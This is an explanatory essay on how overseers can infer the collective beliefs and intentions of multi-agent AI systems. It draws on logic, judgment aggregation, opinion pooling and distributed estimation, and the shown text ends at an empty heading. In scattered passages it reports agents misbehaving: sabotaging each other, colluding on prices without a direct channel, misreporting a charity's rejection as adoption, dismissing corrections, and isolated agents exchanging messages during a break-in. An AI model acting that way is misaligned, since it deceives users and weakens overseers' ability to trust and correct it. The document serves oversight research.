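# Reading what a group of AI agents collectively believes and intends

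## What is a group's world model, and why is reading one agent not enough?

An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that influence one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment. Some agents control robots, and many now run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. The group's overseers, the people responsible for it, have to decide when to let it carry on and when to step in, so they need to know what the group takes to be true and what it is trying to do. But a group can act on a picture of the world that none of its members holds in full. That picture, however it is spread across the members and their records, is the group's world model.

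### Agents and groups

A language model on its own only answers prompts. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it repeatedly. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this loop in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. At the start of a session, the agent receives a prompt with its identity, tools, current goal and memory file, along with the recent chat. It reasons about what to do and takes a single action, such as a click or a message to the other agents. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to its memory. When the memory file grows too long, it summarizes the file and continues from the summary.

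An overseer can look for an agent's beliefs in its transcript and its activations. The transcript records the prompts, the actions and their results, and the messages exchanged during a run. It often includes written reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. Activations are the numbers that the neural network computes internally while it processes that text. Anyone with enough time can read a transcript, but activations look like noise without further tools to interpret them.

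Some groups of agents have a lead. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all running a model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers told the lead to split up the job, a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and assign the parts. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Other groups consist only of peers. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and let them hunt for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents can also influence one another through the files they edit. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents worked in parallel on the same code without active human intervention.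 Real teams mix these arrangements, as the Fermat team did with its lead, database and shared store of code.

### Belief, intent and readouts

Here, a belief is a commitment about the world that an agent stores or encodes and that guides its actions. This operational definition is close to the one in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and it implies nothing about consciousness. For example, if an agent's notes contain the line "the database is down" and the agent restarts the database for that reason, it believes that the database is down. Intent is the outcome that the actions of an agent or a group combine to bring about. Because both definitions depend on what drives behaviour, an agent's beliefs and intent can differ from its own description of them.

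A readout is any summary, estimate or display presented as the group's beliefs or intent. It is faithful if it matches what drives the group's behaviour, and legible if an overseer can understand it correctly in the time available.

### Three agents and an outage

For example, three agents might investigate why some users can no longer log in to a website. Agent A reads the server logs and finds that logins began to fail at 14:05, and only on servers in the western region. Agent B reads the network data and finds that the links are healthy, but the western servers are sending login requests to an address where nothing answers. Agent C reads the record of software releases and finds a dozen entries for that day, including one from 14:00 that replaced the western region's table of addresses.

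From its own findings alone, A would suspect overloaded servers and start more of them. B would suspect that the login database had crashed, and restart it. C would have no reason to suspect any particular release. The agents post their findings in a shared incident file. Together, the findings point to a wrong entry in the new address table, so C undoes the release, and logins work again.

An overseer who read only A's transcript before the findings were combined would have learned that the western servers were failing and that A blamed the load. Both points are correct, but neither indicates what the group was about to do.

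*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) opens with a very similar scenario and then measures how groups cope with it. Its benchmark of 65 tasks uses the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. All agents receive shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each also receives information that no other agent has. The agents do not know that their information differs. In one task, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. One agent knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, another knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute, and only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

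Before discussion, agents with only their own share of the facts chose correctly in 8 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. After discussion, the groups averaged 30.1 percent across 15 models, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts from the start. For an overseer, one agent's share of the facts is therefore a poor guide to the truth. Combining every agent's share is also a poor guide to what the group believes, because the group often decided without using the decisive facts its members held.

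Stronger models have improved on this, though unevenly. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, published in August 2026, groups of four agents running Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option in about 85 percent of episodes, while groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent. So an overseer who has gathered every fragment still has to find out how well these particular agents pool them. In the outage, the three findings might be in three transcripts, but the group might still restart a healthy database because the agents didn't combine them.

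Asking one well-placed agent about the others can mislead us, because that agent may have misunderstood them. Suppose A reads B's remark about healthy links and notes in its memory, "B has ruled out a network cause." B has not, since misdirected requests are central to its finding. Anyone who relies on A for B's view would then believe the opposite of what B believes.

Agents do make mistakes like this about one another. Anthropic's researchers set three copies of the same model to work on one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. An overseer who relied on any one agent's view would have blamed hostile intruders, when the other agents were colleagues with incompatible instructions. Some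 agents did work this out, and 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

A mistaken view of a colleague can also outlast its correction. In an AI Village game, the other agents voted out an agent named Claude Code after it had a technical failure. Kozobarich reports that an administrator confirmed the failure the next day, and that the agents acknowledged the explanation but let their vote stand. One of them later recorded the episode in its memory as Claude Code "falsely claiming platform issues". Someone reading that memory file to learn about Claude Code would find an accusation that the administrator had already contradicted.

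Intent can be harder to find than belief, because a plan may exist only in the way the agents divide the work. For example, the agents repairing the website might work from a shared task list. A adds "move western users to the eastern servers", because the western ones are failing. B adds "close the western links once they are idle", which is its standard procedure. C may not edit the address table of a region in use, so it adds "undo the release when the links are closed". Together, they empty the region and repair it while it has no users, which is a sensible plan that no agent formulated. Someone who read only B's transcript would see an agent cutting off half the website during an outage.

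OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows the same gap between a member's aim and the group's aim, on a far larger scale. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that staff gave some groups of agents versions of the question that called for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof. A transcript from the first set would suggest that the system was trying to prove smoothness, but the effort as a whole aimed to settle the question either way, and the disproof succeeded.

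In that case, the staff who divided the work knew the plan, but sometimes nobody does. In a pricing game, Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, with each agent out for its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and anyone reading their messages would have seen the agreement. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board, and the coordination was visible only in the pattern of prices.

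*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents fairly often conform, or act in ways that resemble collusion, without being instructed to, and that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent this. Bariach and Law (2026) make the general point in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that a group of aligned agents, meaning agents made to act on human values, is not necessarily aligned as a whole. The pricing game is a fair example, since seeking a profit is normal for any one seller.

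### Why nobody can read it all

An overseer could read everything that three agents write, but teams in late 2026 are much larger. The thousand agents that Martin and colleagues described in November worked for 28.7 hours. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI estimates that the work on that problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At ten seconds a message, one person would need 7,500 hours, nearly four working years, to read the messages alone. Large volumes can also arise without anyone planning for them. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according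 to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Ordinary office work is heading the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees there have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring its flow.

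Software therefore does most of the reading. In the Fermat project, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each action offline. Such checks can catch a dangerous command, but an overseer can't learn from them alone what a thousand agents jointly took to be true. B's order to close the western links would look equally alarming or harmless whether or not the group had a sound plan, so the overseer depends on a readout of what the group believed.

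### Faithful or legible

Suppose a tool lists, without error, every belief that influenced the three agents during the outage. The list is faithful, but it runs to 4,000 lines, most of them about timeouts on single servers. The overseer has five minutes to decide whether C may undo the release, and the line about the address table is somewhere past line 3,000. The list is not legible to the overseer in that time, although an engineer with a free afternoon might find it excellent.

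Now suppose the tool shows one sentence: "Western servers overloaded, team adding capacity." This is easy to read, but it was A's view at 14:10, and the group's view has since changed. An overseer who trusts it will be puzzled when C starts to undo a release, and may well stop the right repair. This is the more dangerous of the two failures, because an overseer notices at once when a readout is too long or obscure to use, but an unfaithful sentence can look exactly like a faithful one.

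The agents' own summaries carry this risk. Kozobarich found that memory files in the Village kept conclusions but lost the doubts and reasoning behind them. A later session would rely on entries such as "I checked the document thoroughly". In one project, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling prospective users that the charity's teams had adopted it.

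Faithfulness also differs from truth, because a faithful readout reports what the agents believe even when they are wrong. The Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. A faithful readout would have been "the group believes that the document exists", because this false belief drove the search. Similarly, if B had misread its data and the three agents were about to replace a healthy cable, the overseer would need to see their mistaken belief. A readout that gave the correct diagnosis instead would hide the reason to intervene.

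Time also matters, because agents act on their own summaries. Suppose A writes "B has ruled out a network cause" in its memory file when B has not. The line is wrong about B, but it becomes an accurate guide to A's behavior once A reads it in its next session and stops looking at the network.

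## In what sense can a group believe or intend something?

An overseer who asks what three agents believe about an outage could mean what follows from their combined findings, what they all accept, what most of them would vote for, or how confident they are on average. These answers can differ even if every agent reasons perfectly. Logicians, economists and philosophers worked out most of these differences with people or simple computers in mind, but their definitions apply to language-model agents too.

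### What the members know together

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines several grades of group knowledge for networks of computers. In its definitions, a single agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all the members' combined knowledge would know it. This is the case when the fact holds in every situation that no member can rule out.

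Suppose the outage has four possible causes: the western servers are overloaded, the login database has crashed, the western address table is out of date, or a new table contains a wrong entry. Agent A can rule out the crash, because the other regions use the same database and still work. Agent B can rule out overload, because the servers are sending their requests on time, but to an address where nothing answers. Agent C can rule out the old table, because a release replaced it at 14:00. Each agent alone has three candidates left, and any two who compare notes have two. All three must combine what they know to identify the wrong entry as the cause. So the group has distributed knowledge of the cause before anyone posts anything, although no single agent knows it.

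The higher grades depend on what the agents learn from one another. If C reads the others' findings and works out the cause, someone in the group knows it. Once A and B have read C's conclusion, everyone knows the cause, but A may still be unsure whether B has read the conclusion. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

That endless chain matters when agents have to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses illustrate it with two generals who will win only if they attack together, and whose one messenger may be captured on the way. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but will not attack until he knows that the message arrived. The second confirms, but will not attack until he knows that the confirmation arrived. No number of messages is enough. If some number were, the sender of the last message would attack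 without knowing whether it had arrived, so the plan would work without it. The same argument then removes the message before it, and so on until no messages are left. Two agents face the same problem if they must switch off a service and switch on its replacement at the same instant while communicating over an unreliable link.

Halpern and Moses proved that agents cannot reach common knowledge through messages that may fail to arrive. Agents can often achieve weaker versions, such as a guarantee that everyone will act within a fixed time. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops another version for changing situations where traditional common knowledge does not arise.

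If all the members share one memory and their knowledge depends on its contents, the grades coincide, so whatever any member knows is common knowledge. An incident file resembles such a memory, but language-model agents open it at different times, skip parts of it and work from their own summaries, so an overseer can't assume that they all know what a given line says.

Distributed knowledge is also a better guide to what a group could work out than to what it will do. Under the definition above, an agent knows everything that follows from its evidence, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. Halpern and Moses do not think "knows" has a single correct reading, and they mention a stricter one, in which a computer knows only what is explicitly in its database. The stricter reading is often more useful for predicting behaviour.

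Unlike knowledge, which is true by definition, beliefs can be false. If B had misread its data and also ruled out the wrong entry, the three agents would together have excluded every possible cause. Their combined beliefs would contradict one another, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. An overseer who merges the agents' beliefs therefore needs a way to decide which ones to drop.

### When majorities contradict themselves

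Voting looks like a simpler way to find out what a group thinks. Suppose the agents have to judge whether a release caused an outage with a less obvious cause. They agree that it did if, and only if, it came before the first failure (p) and changed the failing service (q). A accepts both. B accepts p but thinks the release changed a different service. C accepts q but has found a failure that seems to predate the release.

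| | Came first (p) | Touched the service (q) | Caused the fault (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's views are consistent, but most agents accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. An overseer who polls the agents about the cause will report that the group thinks the release was not to blame, while one who polls them about the evidence will report that the group thinks it was.

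This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took from a puzzle about courts with several judges. They also describe a starker case, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so each premise gets two of the three votes. If the group votes on the premises, it will make the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

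List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges at least two separate propositions and their conjunction. It assumes that the rule for combining judgments meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
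- Systematicity: the verdict on each proposition depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The result must also be as rational as the members are, which means it must be complete (the group takes a side on every proposition), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can meet all the requirements.

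The table above contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the group accepts a proposition. Two agents accept p, two accept q and two accept "not both", so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it did not accept. Larger groups with an odd number of members have the same problem if the extra members come in pairs who cancel each other out. In even-sized groups, a tie is enough.

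Each way out gives up one of the assumptions.

| Way out | What it gives up | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss until views line up | Universal domain | If B comes round on q, majorities accept p, q and the conclusion |
| Let one agent decide | Anonymity | With A in charge, the group blames the release |
| Vote on the premises and derive the rest | Systematicity | The group blames the release |
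| Require more than two thirds | Completeness | The group takes no side on anything |
| Keep every majority verdict | Deductive closure, or consistency if the group also accepts what follows | The group accepts p and q but clears the release |

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later theorems showing that relaxing these conditions helps little. If a rule drops only anonymity, for example, a single member has to dictate every judgment. But the dilemma arises only with at least three propositions that conflict only when taken together, so a majority vote is safe for a single yes-or-no question with no connection to others.

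For an overseer, the procedure the group actually uses matters more than the one that looks best in theory. If a lead agent decides, even an accurate tally of the helpers' votes is an unfaithful readout of the group's view. Some groups have no procedure at all. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group can form judgments of its own only if it has some structure for producing them, such as a vote or a protocol for discussion, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks. Agents that share only a folder may be more like that crowd.

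### Averaging confidence

Agents also differ in how sure they are. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.9 that the release caused the fault, and B gives 0.5. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) describes the two most common ways to combine such numbers. In both, each agent i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one.

Linear pooling takes the weighted average:

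P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(x) ∝ P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × …

With equal weights, the linear pool gives (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. For the logarithmic pool, the square root of 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.671 and the square root of 0.1 × 0.5 is 0.224. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25.

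Linear pooling has a problem with new evidence, because the result depends on whether the overseer pools before or after updating. Suppose a log entry turns up that is three times as likely if the release is to blame than if it is not. If the agents update first, A moves to 0.964 and B to 0.75, and the average is 0.857. If the overseer pools first and then updates the 0.70, the result is 0.875. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.90 in either order, so it is called externally Bayesian.

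A problem with logarithmic pooling is that its result depends on how the alternatives are divided. Suppose A splits its remaining 0.10 into 0.09 for overload and 0.01 for a database crash, while B splits its 0.50 into 0.05 and 0.45. Neither agent has changed its probability for the release, but the logarithmic pool for the release rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The linear pool stays at 0.70 because it has the marginalization property, which means that it gives an event the same probability however finely the alternatives are divided. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof by Christian Genest that no rule can have both properties while also respecting unanimous opinions and not giving one agent all the power.

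Some statisticians doubt that this is a real defect. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts, Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, argued that the pooled numbers are not any individual's belief and need not behave like one. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, tie the choice to its purpose, and conclude that fairness of procedure can justify linear pooling but that accuracy cannot. On that view, the 0.70 is a fair summary of two opinions, and someone who has to bet on the cause should look elsewhere. (Estimates that carry error bars need further methods, which the next section covers.)

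Rescaling can also hide incoherence in the agents. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites work by Imel and Qi in which language-model agents sometimes gave a claim and its negation probabilities that did not add up to one. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that a linear pool of incoherent agents is usually incoherent too, whereas a logarithmic pool is always coherent because of the rescaling. A dashboard that used the logarithmic pool would therefore show coherent probabilities even if the agents' own probabilities were incoherent.

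### Whose intention is it?

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of individual intentions. According to his conditions, quoted on the website Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it together, each intends that they do it because of both these intentions and through subplans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh when the plans for each person's part can all be carried out together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that the ability to plan one's own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough for acting together.

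The agents that repaired the website from a shared task list do not meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention. A moved the users, B closed the idle links and C undid the release, but B was only following its standard procedure and had no intention about the repair. The three may still have shared an intention, because Bratman's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but an overseer would not be justified in saying "they intend to repair the region" in his sense. Agent Communications Vault's *Shared Cooperative Activity* similarly describes the agents in many language-model systems as running in parallel with shared context but not cooperating in Bratman's strict sense.

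*Teamwork*, a 1991 paper by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, bases its account of joint intention on commitment. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it and mutually know that they all want it. They stay committed until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. An agent that privately discovers one of these things may stop working towards the goal, but must then try to tell the others.

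If someone outside the group undid the release early, a jointly committed C would tell A and B, and B would leave the links open. In the task-list group, C would find its item already done and say nothing, and B would close the links for no reason. An overseer can therefore look for evidence of joint intention in this sense in the messages agents send when their part of the plan no longer makes sense. On Bratman's account, the overseer would look instead at the agents' plans and at whether each agent adjusts its own plan to fit the others'.

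Both accounts rely on common knowledge or common belief, so in their strict form they face the generals' problem. Both also start from individual members, a starting point Margaret Gilbert disagrees with. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something as a body, and that an account of shared intention has to explain the obligations this commitment creates.

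A more modest view is that a group's intent is only an observer's summary of what the group does. Halpern and Moses treat knowledge in much this way, since they ascribe it to processors from outside and do not require the processors to compute it. On this view, we can say that the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were keeping prices up, even after the researchers had removed every direct channel between them, because that description fits the prices. But many descriptions can fit the same behaviour. "The group is repairing the region" and "the group is shutting down the region" both fit A's and B's actions until C undoes the release.

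We can choose between such summaries by comparing what each predicts when something changes. If an overseer stops the agents from closing the links, a group organised around the repair should look for another way to undo the release. If the group simply stops, the summary overstated what the group intended. Without such a test, any side effect of the group's actions could count as its intent.

### What language-model groups do with split facts

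Hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every member has are misleading, show how far a group's conclusion can fall short of its distributed knowledge. Human groups also do badly at these tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of human studies which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on information everyone had than on information only one member had.

Li and colleagues ran three of their tasks with groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Discussion raised the human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 percent correct, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. It raised the GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when they had all the facts.

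To find out where the groups failed, the researchers made every agent state all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had the same combined evidence in both conditions, so they could reason with the decisive facts but had not shared them. Adding a secretary agent that summarized the discussion each round helped GPT-4.1 much less, raising it to 24.1 percent, because the secretary could only summarize facts that the agents had mentioned. Telling the agents to share everything brought GPT-4.1 to 46.7 percent on the three original tasks.

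More discussion and more agents did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and got worse with 20. Groups of three gained 35 percentage points from discussion, but groups of seven gained less than one. A short protocol worked far better, taking GPT-4.1 from 3.7 to 80 percent. Over two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, and then each summed up the evidence before voting. These models are old, and the 85 percent that groups running Claude Mythos 5 reached in Anthropic's test suggests that newer ones can do much of this unprompted. Still, the protocol result shows that a small change in the rules of discussion can change what a group concludes from the same evidence.

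A group can also reach a distorted conclusion by giving more weight to facts that more of its members hold. This happens in human groups, where psychologists call it the common-knowledge effect (logicians use "common knowledge" more strictly). *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* reports a similar weighting in a language model that made decisions from tagged facts. The tags were the model's only indication of how many members held each fact. An overseer who adds such counts to a shared file to make it easier to read might therefore change the decision.

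Even a correct decision is weak evidence about what the group believes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, gave groups tasks from healthcare and disaster response, and planted misleading facts both with one agent and in the shared information. Averaged over 21 combinations of models and settings, the groups answered correctly 64.7 percent of the time, but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 percent of the time and scored 43.1 percent on reconstructing the true facts. GPT-5 answered 86.2 percent of one set of healthcare questions correctly but scored 33.2 percent on the facts.

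Wan and colleagues found that the corrupted facts appeared far less often in explanations of correct decisions, which suggests that the groups often reached the right answer without using those facts. When the researchers asked for broader clinical plans, which draw on more of the record, 43 percent of the plans based on corrupted records conflicted with those based on the true ones. In the outage, the group might undo the right release while its file still contains the false claim that the eastern servers are faulty, and nobody would notice the error until the next incident in the east.

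### More than a collection?

An overseer may also want to know whether the agents form a group at all, meaning that they adjust to one another rather than merely run side by side. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this using only the agents' behaviour over time. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take on different roles.

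Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The analysis looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide only in combination. A lamp with two switches is a simple example: the position of one switch says nothing about whether the lamp is on, but the positions of both settle it. One of Riedl's measures starts from V, the gap between the group's total and the target. It takes how much V reveals about its own value in the next round, and subtracts how much each agent's guess Xₖ reveals about that value separately:

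S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the total predicts its own future better than the separate contributions can account for. Riedl also tested for synergy between pairs of agents and measured how well trios predict the group's next error. Riedl then compared the scores with those from data in which either the agents' identities or their alignment in time had been shuffled.

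After correction for bias, the first measure was above zero in all three conditions, but this evidence comes from the whole set of groups. Only about 3.5 percent of groups individually passed the test at the 5 percent level, no more than expected by chance, so an overseer judging a single group could conclude little from this measure.

The conditions differed more in how the agents coordinated. When told to think about others, the agents took on more stable, distinct roles, and the behavior of trios predicted the group's next error, which it did not do in the other two conditions. Trios' behavior predicted little more than that of the best pair, so the agents seem to have coordinated by aligning with a common signal. The instruction did not significantly change how often groups hit the target. Across conditions, synergy and redundancy (information that several agents provide in common) predicted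 success in combination but not alone.

Three of the four other models Riedl tried gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting. These results all come from a single guessing game, and the pairwise measure would miss coordination among larger sets of agents. Even a perfect score would show only that the agents' actions fit together, not what they believed or what they were coordinating to do.

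### Matching the notion to the question

After a failure, an overseer may ask whether the group had the evidence to avoid it. This is a question about distributed knowledge, and answering it requires collecting every member's evidence, including that of members who said nothing. Before an action, it is more urgent to know what the group will act on, which depends on its procedure. The group will act on the lead's view if the lead decides, the majority's view if the agents vote, or a line in the incident file if that is what the next agent will read. When the agents vote on linked questions, the overseer needs to see the verdicts on the premises as well as on the conclusion.

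If two agents must change something at the same time, the overseer should ask what each knows about the other's knowledge, and whether a delay between their changes would do harm. If the worry is that agents will continue a plan after it has lost its purpose, the overseer should use Cohen and Levesque's account to check which agent would notice and whether it would tell the others. When agents with no visible contact seem to be working toward the same goal, a statistical test like Riedl's can help show whether they are coordinating, but someone still has to propose what the goal is and test that proposal by changing the conditions.

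## How can many partial views be combined into one estimate?

When each agent's view is a number with a known margin of error, distributed state estimation methods can combine the views more exactly than a vote or an opinion pool. Engineers developed these methods for networks of sensors and robots. Suppose the three agents need to know the minute the outage began, but the server logs for that hour are missing. Each agent estimates the time from indirect evidence, in minutes after 14:00. A estimates 3 from the pattern of repeated login attempts, B estimates 6 from network traffic, and C estimates 12 from the automatic checks that follow a release.

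### Weighing estimates by their precision

The variance of an estimate is the average of its squared error, so an estimate with a variance of 4 is typically off by about two minutes. If two unbiased estimates have independent errors, the most precise combination weights each by the inverse of its variance. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, write this rule in information form, where the information in an estimate is one divided by its variance. For a single number, it becomes:

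1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

x/P = x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the combined estimate and its variance. B's estimate of 6 and C's estimate of 12 each have a variance of 4, so the information in each is 1/4. The total is 1/2, so the combined variance is 2, and the combined estimate is 9. If C's variance were 12, its estimate would count for a third as much as B's, and the combined estimate would be 7.5 with a variance of 3.

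The combined variance does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. B and C would also reach 9 with a variance of 2 if they had both estimated 9, so an overseer who sees only the result cannot tell that they disagree by six minutes. If the stated variances are right and the errors are normal, a gap of six minutes or more should occur only about one time in thirty, so it would be worth checking whether B and C are dating the same event.

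The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things that change, applies the same rule repeatedly. It predicts the present state from the last estimate, adds variance for whatever may have changed since then, and combines the prediction with a new measurement. In information form, this last step adds the information in the measurement to the information in the prediction. The starting minute of an outage does not change, so here the prediction is the last estimate. If the group's estimate is 9 with a variance of 2, and a new, independent clue points to 7 with a variance of 2, the estimate moves to 8 and the variance falls to 1.

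An ordinary Kalman filter needs all the measurements in one place. Olfati-Saber proved in *Distributed Kalman Filter with Embedded Consensus Filters* (2005) that each sensor in a network can compute the central filter's estimate from two averages over the whole network. The first is the average of the measurements after dividing each by its variance, and the second is the average information, where information is the inverse of variance. These averages are enough because information adds up across sensors. For measurements of 3, 6 and 12, each with a variance of 4, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gives the combined estimate, 7. A sensor that also knows there are three sensors can multiply the average information by three and take the inverse to get the combined variance, 1.33.

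Olfati-Saber simulated 200 sensors tracking a moving object. They communicated over 1,074 links, compared with the 19,900 needed to link every sensor to every other, and their estimates were almost identical to those of a central filter. The proof assumes that the sensors' errors are uncorrelated. The first algorithm also worked only if every sensor measured the same aspects of the object, as Olfati-Saber later noted in *Distributed Kalman filtering for sensor networks* (2007). A, B and C are useful to one another mainly because they measure different aspects, and the 2007 paper modifies the algorithm to address this limitation.

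### Agreeing on an average

The sensors still need a way to find those averages when each one can talk only to its neighbours. In averaging consensus, each agent repeatedly moves its value part of the way towards its neighbours' values. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the update as

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

where xᵢ(k) is agent i's value in round k, the sum runs over agent i's neighbours, and ε is the step size.

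Suppose A and C can each talk to B but not to each other, and the step is 1/3. In the first round, A moves a third of the way from 3 to B's 6, to 4. C moves a third of the way from 12 to 6, to 10. B has one neighbour 3 below it and another 6 above, so it moves up by (6 − 3)/3 = 1, to 7.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
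| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 7 | 8.33 | 7 | 2.67 |

The mean stays at 7 because when A and B compare estimates, one gains exactly what the other loses. The gap shrinks by a third each round.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the agents will converge on the mean if two conditions hold. First, two-way links must connect all of them, directly or through others. Second, the step must be positive but less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. B has two neighbours, so any positive step below 1/2 is safe. With a step of 1, the agents would go from 3, 6, 12 to 6, 9, 6, then 9, 3, 9, then 3, 15, 3. The mean would still be 7, but the swings would grow without limit.

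The speed depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, λ₂, which is higher in better-connected networks. Each round leaves at most 1 − ελ₂ of the disagreement. For the line of three, λ₂ is 1, which gives the two thirds in the table. If A and C could also talk to each other, λ₂ would be 3, and all three would reach 7 in a single round. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a larger network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, in which randomly rewiring some links to reach across the network could raise λ₂ more than 1,500-fold.

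Agents can agree on a value that is not the average of their estimates. If C ignored the others and kept repeating 12, A and B would gradually move to 12 too. If both A and C refused to move, the group would never agree. An overseer therefore needs to know what rule the agents followed before treating their shared value as a summary of what each of them found.

### What one agent reveals about the others

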